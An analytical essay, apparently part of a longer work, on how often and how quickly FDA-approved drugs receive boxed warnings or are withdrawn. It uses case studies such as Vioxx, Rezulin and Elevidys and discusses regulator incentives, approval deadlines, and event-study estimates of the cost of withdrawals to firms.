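*Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) covers the 548 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999. The researchers searched 26 annual volumes of a standard reference book of drug labels to find when each boxed warning first appeared. By 2000, 45 drugs (8.2%) had gained a new boxed warning after approval, and 16 (2.9%) had left the market for safety reasons. Five drugs were in both groups, so 56 (10.2%) were affected.

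That 10.2% understates the risk, because some of the drugs had been on sale for only a year or two. Lasser and colleagues adjusted for how long each drug had been observed and estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal over 25 years, and a 4% chance of withdrawal alone. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of the drug's introduction, and half of all the changes, including warnings, came within seven years.

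The same research group later studied 748 drugs approved from 1975 to 2009, using a longer observation period. Of these, 15.2% received at least one boxed warning and 4.3% were withdrawn for safety reasons, according to The Hospitalist. Half of the boxed warnings appeared only after a drug had been on the market for 12 years, and some drugs were withdrawn after as long as 30 years.

More recent studies find safety problems in an even larger share of drugs, mainly because they count more kinds of regulatory action. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. Besides withdrawals and new boxed warnings, they included safety communications, which are public notices from the FDA about a risk. They counted 123 events, of which 61 were boxed warnings, 59 were safety communications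 and only three were withdrawals. 32% of the drugs had at least one event, and the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

The newest broad study, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues), extended the period to drugs approved up to 2019 and followed them through 2024. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) is narrower, covering cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on limited evidence. It also counts ordinary label warnings, which is one reason its total is so high. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* divides the actions in the Doernberg study into withdrawals and warnings.

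| Study | Drugs followed | Any safety action counted | New boxed warning | Safety withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasser and colleagues | 548 approved 1975–1999 | 10.2% | 8.2% | 2.9% |
| Downing and colleagues | 222 approved 2001–2010 | 32.0% | 61 warnings (some drugs may have had several) | 3 withdrawals |
| Doernberg and colleagues | 560 approved 2001–2019 | 23.2% | 14.5% | 1.4% |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 cancer drugs approved 2011–2020 | 69.2% | 11.5% | 3.8% |

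About 1% to 4% of drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons in all of these studies and in other large counts. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that 4.2% of the drugs Canada approved from 1990 to 2009 were withdrawn, nearly all for safety reasons. A US analysis with the same main title found that 3.0% of 1,310 drugs approved from 1980 to 2021 were withdrawn for safety reasons. So a firm whose drug turns out to have a serious side effect should usually expect a warning and continued sales.

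Minor label changes are even more frequent. A review, *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development*, cites a study of 382 drugs approved between 1997 and 2016. Drugs that went through the FDA's faster approval routes averaged 0.94 safety-related label changes a year, compared with 0.68 for the others. Labels can also become less severe. In *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents*, 14 of 37 cancer drugs gained a boxed warning after approval, but four ended up with fewer boxed warnings than they started with.

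Regulators do not always apply a warning to similar drugs at the same time. Lasser and colleagues give the example of beta-blockers, a family of heart drugs that can worsen heart disease if a patient stops taking them suddenly. Timolol received a boxed warning about this in 1983, metoprolol in 1985 and atenolol in 1987, while three others had none when the study ended. An antifungal drug's label also carried a boxed warning about a life-threatening interaction with the allergy drug terfenadine a year before terfenadine's own label did. The FDA clearly knew of the danger by then, so a lack of evidence can hardly explain the delay.

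### Did new powers make the FDA faster?

A 2007 law let the FDA order label changes and require post-approval safety studies. If negotiations over label wording had been delaying warnings, warnings should have come sooner after the law passed.

Doernberg and colleagues tested this by comparing drugs approved before and after the law took effect in March 2008. After adjusting for differences between the drugs, they estimated that the newer ones reached their first safety action in 40% of the time the older ones took. But the uncertainty range was 15% to 107%, so the data are consistent with anything from a very large acceleration to none. AJMC described the timelines as "largely unchanged" in its headline, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

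The difference was clearer among the 91 drugs that had a safety action within five years of approval. Their median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. According to AJMC, the researchers think the FDA's new power over labels could explain the drop, although they did not design the study to establish causes. The comparison also leaves out drugs whose first safety action came after five years, which the law may or may not have sped up.

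The study also suggests that how quickly a drug's harms are detected depends on how many people take it and how closely it is monitored. Among the more recent approvals, drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long as others to reach a first safety action, presumably because fewer patients were taking them. Drugs for which the FDA had required a follow-up study at approval took about a third as long as the rest. Similarly, Mooghali and colleagues found later safety actions for 12 of the 13 cancer drugs whose required studies included safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. The required studies may have uncovered problems that would otherwise have been missed, but the FDA may also have required them for the drugs it was already most worried about.

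Faster approval may leave more of a drug's dangers to be discovered after it goes on sale. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) reports that drugs approved after a 1992 law meant to speed up FDA reviews had 26.7 new boxed warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs, compared with 21.2 before it. Downing and colleagues found that safety events were about twice as frequent for drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline for a decision, but less than half as frequent for drugs reviewed in under 200 days. This may be because the FDA decides quickly when the evidence is good, while reviewers still have doubts about drugs they approve just before the deadline.

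### Harmful drugs that nobody withdrew

Studies of withdrawal lags leave out harmful drugs that are still on sale. Suppose ten drugs are too dangerous to keep on the market. Regulators withdraw five of them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 years after the first report of harm, and the other five are still on sale ten years after the first report. The median lag in a study of withdrawn drugs would be three years, because the study would include only the first five. The real lags are therefore probably longer than the published ones, but nobody knows by how much, because there is no agreed list of drugs that regulators should have withdrawn but did not.

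Following every approved drug shows how many had a safety action, but not how many needed one. Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 10% of side effects are reported to the FDA's voluntary system. Downing acknowledged to Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, that the analysis could not show whether the "right number" of safety problems was coming to light.

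Some withdrawals recorded as commercial may also have been made for safety reasons. Onakpoya and colleagues excluded 75 products from their largest study because the records gave a commercial reason. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* lists 42 withdrawn medicines among those the EU approved centrally between 2011 and 2023. Firms gave commercial reasons for 41 of them. The exception was Picato, a skin gel approved in 2012 and withdrawn in 2020 after evidence linked it to skin cancer. In trials, no patient had used it for more than three days.

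A manufacturer's commercial reason for discontinuing a drug can be true but incomplete. Bindel and Seifert identified 166 drugs that have left the US market since 1955, of which the FDA withdrew 78 and manufacturers discontinued 88. Some manufacturers stopped selling a drug because it damaged the liver. Others discontinued a drug that was losing sales to safer competitors, which made it hard to separate side effects from poor sales as the reason.

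### What counts as the first report

The researchers dated the start of each lag by taking a withdrawn drug and searching backwards for the earliest report of the side effect that ended its sale. They knew which report mattered, but a regulator at the time would have seen it among many others, most of which were never confirmed. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a check on 63 suspected side effects that doctors had described in five medical journals in 1997. Nobody had studied 52 of them in further detail, and controlled studies supported the suspected link in only three cases.

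For much of a six-year lag, therefore, a regulator may have had only one or two ambiguous cases, rather than convincing evidence that it ignored. The reason for the delay hardly matters to a firm deciding how much to spend on prevention, because it can go on selling the drug either way. But anyone who wants to shorten the delay needs to know the reason, because a regulator that is short of evidence needs better monitoring, while one that is reluctant to act needs stronger powers or more resolve.

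The published date can also be later than the first sign of harm. Of eight deaths linked to the withdrawn drug dithiazanine iodide, only two appeared in the medical literature, and the other six were in a drug company's brochure. Sometimes the first sign comes before the drug goes on sale. Lasser and colleagues note that researchers had linked the bowel drug alosetron to ischemic colitis, a dangerous loss of blood supply to the bowel, before the FDA approved it in February 2000. It left the market that November because of the condition.

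## Which harms lead to withdrawal and which do not?

A drug often stays on sale because nobody is sure that it caused the injuries doctors have reported. That doubt lasts longer when the injury is also common among people who never took the drug. A few cases of an otherwise rare injury can be convincing, but when the injury is already common, a drug can harm thousands of patients before any doctor notices anything unusual.

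### Rare injuries and common ones

To use invented numbers, suppose a million people take a drug for a year and it injures 1,000 of them. If the injury is acute liver failure, only one of the million would have had it without the drug, whereas if it is a heart attack, 10,000 would have had one anyway.

| | Liver failure | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cases without the drug | 1 | 10,000 |
| Cases with the drug | 1,001 | 11,000 |
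| Share of cases that the drug caused | 99.9% | 9% |
| People needed to detect the harm | About 3,000 users | About 160,000 users and 160,000 non-users |

The drug injures 1,000 people whether it causes liver failure or heart attacks. A doctor who blames it for a case of liver failure will almost always be right. Among 3,000 users, there is a 95% chance of at least one case within the year, compared with 0.3% if the drug were harmless. But a doctor who blames the drug for a heart attack will be wrong ten times out of eleven. To detect the extra heart attacks, researchers would have to compare two groups, and even with 160,000 people in each, they would have a one-in-five chance of missing the difference.

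A larger increase is easier to detect, but detecting it still requires comparing people who take the drug with people who don't. If the drug doubled the risk of a heart attack, a one-year trial with about 2,300 people in each group would probably reveal it. A doctor with 100 patients on the drug would see about two heart attacks a year instead of one, and would have little reason to suspect the drug.

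People trace rare, distinctive injuries to a drug much more easily than they trace extra cases of a common illness. This difference is the *attribution asymmetry*, and withdrawals fit the pattern fairly well. In the large study by Onakpoya and colleagues, liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawal, accounting for 81 of 462 products. Immune reactions accounted for 79, heart damage for 63 and cancer for 61. But these counts include only harms that somebody traced to a drug, so they don't measure how much harm of each kind drugs cause.

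David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, described a similar mix to the US Senate in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*. He had recommended withdrawing 12 drugs over 20 years, and ten of them had left the market. The withdrawals he had worked on included drugs that caused liver failure, the destruction of red blood cells and severe muscle injury, as well as a decongestant that caused strokes in young women. Strokes are common in old age but unusual enough in young women that a doctor would look for a cause.

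When a drug is suspected of causing a common disease, regulators can also act on animal experiments, without waiting for extra cases to appear among patients. Such experiments were the best evidence for 49 of the withdrawals that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, although a drug that harms animals may not harm people.

### Vioxx, from approval to withdrawal

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999. It belonged to a new class of arthritis drugs, the COX-2 inhibitors, designed to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers. COX-2 inhibitors became one of the ten most widely used types of prescription medicine in Australia (Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom, 2004, *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*).

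Merck's VIGOR trial compared a high dose of Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx roughly halved the rate of serious stomach and gut injuries, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of the drug class. But *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that patients on Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks.

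The trial had no placebo group, so the result could mean either that Vioxx was causing heart attacks or that naproxen was preventing them. The researchers who ran the trial suggested that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does, and Merck said that Vioxx was safe. To account for a fivefold difference by itself, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. In 2002, according to Graham, one large study found that high-dose Vioxx doubled the risk of a heart attack, and another found that naproxen did not affect it.

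The FDA changed the label in 2002, about 18 months after the VIGOR results were published. It did not put the new information in the "Warnings" section, and Graham testified that doctors kept prescribing the high dose just as often.

Graham had meanwhile begun a study of patients at Kaiser Permanente, a health system in California, which took almost three years. It covered 1.39 million patients, of whom 26,748 had taken Vioxx, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. In August 2004, Graham reported that high doses raised the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death 3.7-fold, and low doses 1.5-fold, compared with the rival drug Celebrex. The Pink Sheet's *FDA/Kaiser Study Revises Cardiovascular Risk For Merck's Vioxx* later reported a corrected figure of 1.34, compared with people who had not taken such painkillers recently.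 Because the comparison group changed too, it is hard to tell how much the correction mattered.

Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on September 30, 2004, almost four years after the publication of VIGOR, because of the results of another Merck trial. That trial, APPROVe, tested whether Vioxx could stop growths in the bowel from coming back. Among its 2,586 patients, 46 of those on Vioxx had harmful blood clots, compared with 26 of those on a placebo. Because the comparison was with a placebo, nobody could attribute the difference to naproxen.

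Merck's chief executive told the Senate that the combined trials before APPROVe had shown no difference between Vioxx and placebo in confirmed heart events, according to HCPLive. Joseph Ross and colleagues later pooled 30 placebo-controlled trials to check what Merck could have known. By December 2000, patients on Vioxx were dying or suffering harmful clots at 2.18 times the rate of patients on placebo, HealthDay reported. Both statements could be accurate, because Ross and colleagues counted deaths from any cause and a wider range of clotting events. Most of the trials had so few events that the choice of what to count can determine whether a danger is visible.

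Nobody knows how many people Vioxx harmed. The Kaiser study led to an estimate of almost 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, which Graham called extremely conservative. Graham used the risks in Merck's two trials to estimate 88,000 to 139,000, and thought that 30% to 40% of those patients had probably died. The cardiologist Eric Topol estimated as many as 160,000 heart attacks and strokes.

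Estimates like these depend heavily on how much the drug is assumed to raise the risk. If a drug doubles the risk of a heart attack, it causes about three times as many extra heart attacks as it would if it multiplied the risk by 1.34. Nobody can settle the matter by listing the victims, because any of these patients might have had a heart attack anyway.

### Two drugs with distinctive injuries

The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. Some of their babies were born with shortened or missing limbs, a defect most doctors had never seen. In 1961, a doctor in Germany and another in Australia independently connected these births with the drug, without needing a trial. The German manufacturer withdrew it within two weeks of the German doctor's warning, after four years on sale. Graham put the number of affected children at 5,000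 to 10,000. Even a distinctive injury can go unexplained for years if each doctor sees only a case or two and the mother took the drug months earlier.

Troglitazone, sold as Rezulin, could cause liver failure. Its manufacturer stopped selling it in the UK in December 1997, within months of its launch there. In the United States it stayed on sale until March 2000, while the FDA relied on label changes and monitoring that Graham called "utterly ineffective". Graham understood that US sales were about $2 million a day, which would come to more than $1.5 billion over the extra two years. The FDA knew about the liver failures throughout, so attribution alone does not explain the delay. It asked for the withdrawal only after two similar drugs had come onto the market and appeared safer for the liver, which gave patients an alternative.

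### Why regulators act, and why they wait

A regulator that is too lenient with new drugs lets harmful ones onto the market. One that is too strict leaves patients without useful treatments and leads companies to develop fewer new ones, as the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, points out. The harm from leniency is much easier to see, because a patient injured by an approved drug can name both the drug and the agency that approved it, while a patient who dies because a drug never reached the market looks like any other victim of the disease.

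The FDA owes much of its reputation to avoiding visible mistakes. Its reviewer Frances Kelsey spared the United States most of the harm from thalidomide by refusing to approve it, and Congress strengthened the agency's powers in 1962. When an approved drug proves dangerous, blaming the agency may be unfair. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* describes work by Carpenter and Ting, who argue that a withdrawal is not necessarily evidence of a regulatory error. The approval process may have had no way to detect the side effect, and the agency may have looked for it properly afterwards. But an agency can hardly count on the public to distinguish such cases from regulatory errors.

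The Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2006), in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation*, gives a reason why a regulator may be slow to withdraw a harmful drug: a withdrawal can look like an admission that the agency should never have approved it. This works against the fear of blame, which should make the regulator act quickly once people know about the harm. At the time, the FDA office that approved new drugs also had legal authority over them afterwards, while the safety specialists in Graham's office could only advise it. Carpenter acknowledges that it is hard to prove concern for reputation weakened scrutiny, but FDA staff had complained of it for decades. The reviewer John Nestor told Congress in 1963 that the agency discouraged its staff from questioning past approvals.

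Graham gave a similar account of the months before the Vioxx withdrawal. When Graham concluded that doctors should stop prescribing the high dose, the head of the office that approves drugs suggested changing the conclusions, because the FDA was "not contemplating" such a warning. Eight days before Merck withdrew the drug, a senior FDA manager called the Kaiser study "a scientific rumor". This is one side of a bitter dispute within the agency, but it fits with how slowly the label was changed.

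Graham also objected to the standard of proof. Before approval, a firm must show convincingly that its drug works, which protects patients from useless drugs. After approval, Graham said, the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not. Graham compared this to refusing to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 80%. The comparison is loose, since a statistical test does not give the probability that a drug is dangerous. A high standard of proof most favours drugs that cause illnesses that are already common, because only a very large study can prove that such a drug is harmful.

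Patients can also press a regulator to keep a drug. Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* divides an agency's reputation into several parts, including whether it makes the right decisions and whether it shows compassion to the people affected, according to *Drug Kingpin* in Issues in Science and Technology. Withdrawing a drug may improve an agency's reputation for making the right decisions but damage its reputation for compassion. After the bowel drug alosetron left the market in 2000, patients who had found nothing else that worked campaigned for its return, and the FDA allowed it back in 2002 with restrictions.

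The harm from a missing drug is therefore hard to see only if the drug was never available. Once people have used a drug, those who would lose it know who they are and can organise. A regulator that was cautious about approving the drug may then become just as cautious about removing it.

The FDA's lack of milder penalties made the problem worse. As of September 2004, companies had not started 68% of the 1,191 follow-up studies they had promised, according to Carpenter. The agency could not fine them or restrict their advertising, and its threat to suspend a drug's approval was as hard to believe as in the label disputes before 2007.

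### Approvals close to a deadline

The FDA's deadlines for reviewing new drugs offer another test of whether regulators respond most to mistakes that others can see. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to help fund these reviews, and the agency has promised in return to review 90% of applications by a deadline. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

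Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, point out that a missed deadline is obvious and can quickly cost the FDA money, while the damage from a hasty approval is uncertain and may take years to appear. They therefore expected the FDA to rush some approvals just before the deadline, and found that approvals did bunch at that point. For important new drugs with a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, that likelihood had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak.

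Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline also seemed less safe. Among drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, they had 3.3 times the odds of a later boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

The FDA had disputed an earlier version of this work in 2008. It said it could not reproduce the numbers, and a deputy director said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted missing four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. In the revised figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a boxed warning or withdrawal, compared with 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Those 88 drugs are far from a vast majority of the 314 total,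 so the two sides evidently counted differently. The percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few corrections could change the result considerably.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied to the 2012 paper in *Time Enough for Safety*. They corrected what they considered errors in the data, adjusted for other differences between the drugs, and found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the critics had an interest in the outcome. Downing and colleagues also found more safety events among drugs approved near a deadline, which gives the original claim some independent support. The evidence that deadlines change when the FDA approves drugs is much stronger than the evidence that they make those drugs less safe.

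The FDA has no comparable deadline for deciding whether to withdraw a drug. It can therefore wait for another study without immediate consequences for itself, even if patients are being harmed in the meantime.

### Elevidys: both pressures within weeks

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Peter Marks, then the FDA's head of gene therapy, approved it in 2023 and widened its use in 2024, overruling reviewers who doubted the evidence that it worked. In the first half of 2025, two patients who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after treatment. The manufacturer, Sarepta Therapeutics, stopped supplying it for such patients in June. In July, news emerged that a third person had died of liver failure, this time in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus to deliver its gene.

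On July 18, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company refused at first, saying it had seen no new safety problem in patients who could still walk, but agreed three days later. Families of boys with Duchenne protested. Their sons were losing muscle that no treatment could restore, so even a short suspension could matter. The FDA was also investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who had received the therapy. On July 28, it announced that Elevidys had not caused this death and recommended that Sarepta resume shipments for patients who could walk.

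The pause for those patients lasted about a week. In November, the FDA added a boxed warning about liver injury and limited Elevidys to patients who can walk, so patients who cannot walk lost access to the treatment.

The FDA acted after very few deaths, as one would expect with such a distinctive injury. Marks's departure may also have made it easier for the agency to question this approval. The new head of gene therapy, Vinay Prasad, had criticised the drug before joining the agency. Prasad resigned the day after the FDA's reversal, following attacks from political activists, and returned less than two weeks later.

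Pressure from patients and politicians may have shortened the suspension, but the evidence had also changed. The FDA had ruled out Elevidys as the cause of the boy's death in Brazil, and both patients who had died of liver failure after taking it had been unable to walk. Outsiders cannot tell how much the pressure and the evidence each mattered. In the same week, the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended against licensing Elevidys because it was not convinced that the therapy worked. That decision was probably easier because the drug was not yet on sale in the EU.

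### Which dangers firms have reason to prevent

The attribution asymmetry affects the expected penalty, a·d·L, in the earlier model of prevention. Suppose a firm in the worked example expects 80% of liver failures to lead to an immediate withdrawal that costs it $1,000 million. Its expected penalty is $800 million per incident, and it spends about $42 million on prevention. If it instead expects only 10% of extra heart attacks to lead to withdrawal, and only after four years, the expected penalty falls to $57 million at a 15% discount rate. The firm then spends nothing on prevention, even if the two dangers would do the public equal harm.

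The threat of withdrawal therefore works best against unusual injuries that appear soon after treatment, especially when patients can take another drug instead. It gives firms much less reason to prevent a small rise in a common illness or an injury that takes years to develop. The threat is also weak when patients have no alternative and would fight to keep the drug, though keeping it on sale may then be the right decision.

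A firm still takes a risk if it ignores common illnesses. Merck eventually withdrew Vioxx, at great cost, and a drug with so many users attracts researchers who can compare large groups of patients. But the trial that ended its sales took place only because Merck hoped to find a new use for the drug. Without that trial, Vioxx might have stayed on the market longer.

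## What does a withdrawal cost the firm?

On the day Merck withdrew Vioxx, its shares fell by nearly 27%. Economists use falls like this to estimate *L*, the loss that a firm in the earlier model spends money to avoid. That loss includes lost sales, but the firm may also face lawsuits, wary customers and a stricter regulator, and many of these costs arrive years later. Share prices give an estimate within days because they depend on what investors expect the firm to earn.

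### How an event study works

An *event study* estimates the cost of news to a firm from its share price around the announcement. Since share prices also move for other reasons, researchers have to work out what would have happened without the news. Higgins, Yan and Chatterjee (2018), in *Unpacking the effects of adverse regulatory events*, did this for changes to drug labels. They used the 250 days before each announcement to estimate how the firm's shares normally moved with the market:

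normal return = α + β × market return

Here α is the shares' average drift and β is their sensitivity to the market. The *abnormal return* is the actual return minus the normal return. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days around the announcement and multiply the total by the firm's market value.

Suppose a firm worth $100 billion has an α of zero and a β of 0.8. On the day it withdraws a drug, its shares fall by 6% and the market falls by 1%. The normal return is −0.8%, so the abnormal return is −5.2% and the estimated loss is $5.2 billion.

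Smaller losses can be detected only by averaging over many firms. If a share price typically moves 1.5% a day for reasons unrelated to the announcement, it will typically move about 2.6% over three days, which would hide a loss of 0.5%. Averaging over 400 announcements reduces this noise to about 0.13%.

The method captures only what surprises investors. If news of the danger leaks early, part of the fall in share price comes before the measurement starts, and if the firm has other news that week, the estimate includes the effect of that news too. Conti, Huskamp and Berndt (2011) had both problems with just nine drugs in *The Effect of FDA Advisories on Branded Pharmaceutical Firms' Valuations*. The press had mentioned three of the FDA's warnings in advance, and three firms had unrelated news at about the same time. Investors can also misjudge what an incident will cost.

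A more serious difficulty for a regulator is that investors often learn on the same day that a drug is dangerous and that its sales will stop. The regulator controls only whether sales stop, but the share price responds to both pieces of news. An event study therefore measures the cost of the whole incident and probably overstates how much the threat of withdrawal adds to it.

### Losses after recalls

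Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, compared shareholders' losses after drug and car recalls with the direct costs, such as repairing the cars or destroying the drugs. Shareholders lost far more, by one estimate about twelve times as much. Jarrell and Peltzman could not say what made up the difference, but suggested lower sales, higher spending on quality and a loss of political goodwill.

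Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reexamined the car results in a paper with the same main title, *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, and found little evidence of significant losses from car recalls. A later study by Barber and Darrough did find significant losses. A small effect would not be surprising, since a car recall usually means a free repair while the model stays on sale.

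A more recent study, *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2013), covers 816 US recalls from 2006 to 2010 of products including food, drugs, cars and medical devices. The recalling firms lost an average of 1.72% of their value, or about $286 million, over the 11 days around the announcement. Their sales then fell compared with those of similar firms, and they spent more on advertising.

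*Wealth Effect of Drug Withdrawals on Firms and Their Competitors* (Ahmed, Gardella and Nanda, 2002) found that shareholders suffered significant losses when reports of a drug's side effects appeared and again when the firm withdrew the drug. An event study of the withdrawal date alone would miss the earlier loss. Firms with a lower market value suffered larger losses, perhaps because a single drug accounts for more of their business.

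Large losses do not deter every firm equally. Kini and colleagues found that firms with more debt, or closer to financial distress, had more recalls. This fits the argument that a firm with little left to lose takes less care, but struggling firms may also have more recalls because they have older factories or worse managers.

### Merck after Vioxx

Merck's shares fell $12.07 to $33 on the day it withdrew Vioxx. Deseret News' *Merck's stock plunges after recall of drug Vioxx* (2004) put the loss in market value at $28 billion, and CNN/Money's *Merck yanks arthritis drug Vioxx* (2004) put it at $25 billion. Merck's reported earnings imply that it had about 2.2 billion shares, which would make the loss roughly $27 billion.

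Vioxx had brought in $2.5 billion a year, according to Reuters (2004), or about 11% of Merck's sales. Merck's *2004 Annual Report* lists $491.6 million for returned pills and $700 million to $750 million in lost sales in the last three months of 2004. Even so, Merck's total sales rose by 2% that year. Its profit fell from $6.6 billion to $5.8 billion, CNN/Money (2005) reported, partly because Merck set aside $604 million for legal defence.

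Lost sales alone cannot explain a $27 billion fall. Ten more years of Vioxx sales at the same rate would have brought in $25 billion, before the cost of making and selling the pills. Investors must have expected other losses, probably from lawsuits. Pink Sheet's *Merck's Novel Vioxx Settlement May Set Standard To Resolve Litigation* reports that Wyeth eventually set aside $21.1 billion for claims over the diet drugs known as fen-phen, which left the market in 1997 after doctors linked them to heart valve disease.

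Merck fared much better than Wyeth. In November 2007, it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle the pending US lawsuits, which involved 47,000 plaintiffs, according to JURIST's *Merck to pay $4.85B to settle all pending Vioxx lawsuits* (2007). That is about $100,000 per plaintiff, but only $35,000 to $55,000 per victim if divided among all the victims in Graham's higher estimate. Liability made Merck pay a substantial sum, but probably much less than the harm.

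In 2008, Merck reported sales of $23.9 billion and a profit of $7.8 billion, both higher than in 2003. Later years are harder to compare because Merck merged with Schering-Plough in 2009, but its 2010 accounts still included a new reserve for Vioxx. Merck's recovery shows that a firm with many other products can survive the loss of one that brought in a ninth of its sales, though a firm that depended on one product might not. The withdrawal may still have been expensive, since Merck might have earned even more if Vioxx had been safe.

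### The cost of a label change

On the day Merck withdrew Vioxx, its chief executive said the company could perhaps have kept selling the drug, but he thought withdrawal was the responsible choice because patients had alternatives, according to California Healthline's *Merck Withdraws Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. In February 2005, the FDA's advisers voted 17 to 15 that the drug's benefits and risks supported selling it in the United States. With a new label, Merck would have kept some of its sales, but new patients who had heart attacks might also have sued.

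Label changes usually cost a firm far less than Merck lost. Higgins and colleagues studied drugs on sale in both the United States and the United Kingdom between 2003 and 2009. They compared a drug's US sales after the FDA changed its label with its sales in the UK, where the label had not changed. US sales fell by an average of 16.9% within two years. The fall was 15.6% for the mildest changes, called precautions, and 36.3% for warnings and boxed warnings.

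The firm's shares lost between 0.49% and 0.76% of their value, or $569 million to $882 million on average. Lost sales of the drug accounted for only about $186 million of this. Higgins and colleagues attribute the rest to a decline in future innovation, but an event study cannot separate that from the effects of expected lawsuits or damage to the firm's reputation. Investors may also have expected more bad news about the same drug, since 72% of drugs that received a precaution later had another label change.

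Conti and colleagues found much larger losses after FDA warnings that required label changes, with shares down 3% after three days and 11% after five. For a firm of the average size in Higgins and colleagues' study, an 11% loss would be about $13 billion, almost half of what Merck lost by withdrawing one of its best-selling drugs. That seems too much for a warning, and Conti and colleagues' sample of nine drugs is too small to rule out coincidence.

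By the lower estimates, Merck lost 30 to 50 times as much from withdrawing Vioxx as a firm loses from an average label change. Vioxx was an extreme case, so a typical withdrawal probably costs much less. But among drugs approved from 2001 to 2019, new boxed warnings were only about ten times as common as safety withdrawals. If a withdrawal costs more than ten times as much as a boxed warning, withdrawals still make up the larger part of a firm's expected penalty when it launches a drug.

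A firm may save money by accepting a warning label early. Eli Lilly set aside $1.2 billion to settle claims that the label of its antipsychotic Zyprexa had not adequately warned of diabetes, Pink Sheet reported. A clearer label might have reduced Lilly's sales somewhat, but it would have weakened the patients' claims.

### What happens to rivals

When one firm withdraws a product, its rivals may pick up its customers. But they may also face stricter rules, or lose their own customers if people start to distrust all similar products. Researchers disagree about whether the gains to rivals outweigh the losses. Besides the studies of drugs, the table includes *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, which covers US recalls in several industries.

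| Study | Announcements | Firm's own shareholders | Rivals' shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dranove and Olsen (1994), in *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements* | Dangerous drugs, early 1960s | Lost | Lost |
| Dranove and Olsen | Drug recalls, 1970s and 1980s | Lost | No clear effect |
| Jarrell and Peltzman | Drug withdrawals, 1974–1982 | Lost | Lost about 1% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Drug withdrawals, 1966–1998 | Lost | Gained |
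| Kini and colleagues | 816 recalls, 2006–2010 | Lost 1.72% | Lost slightly |
| *Product Recalls and Security Prices* | 1,460 recalls, 1990–2014 | Lost | Gained in the short term |

If a firm has ten rivals of its own size and each loses 1% of its value, their combined loss equals a tenth of the firm's value.

Dranove and Olsen suggest that losses spread across the industry in the early 1960s because investors took each dangerous drug as a sign that stricter and more expensive rules were coming. Sales of other drugs did not fall, so patients had probably not come to distrust medicines in general. The losses fell on firms exposed to American regulation, just before Congress tightened drug-testing requirements in 1962, while European drug makers that did little business in the United States did not lose value. Recalls in the 1970s and 1980s did not signal new rules, and only the firms that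 made the drugs lost value. Jarrell and Peltzman's result for 1974 to 1982 conflicts with this last finding, so the explanation is more secure for the 1960s than for later years.

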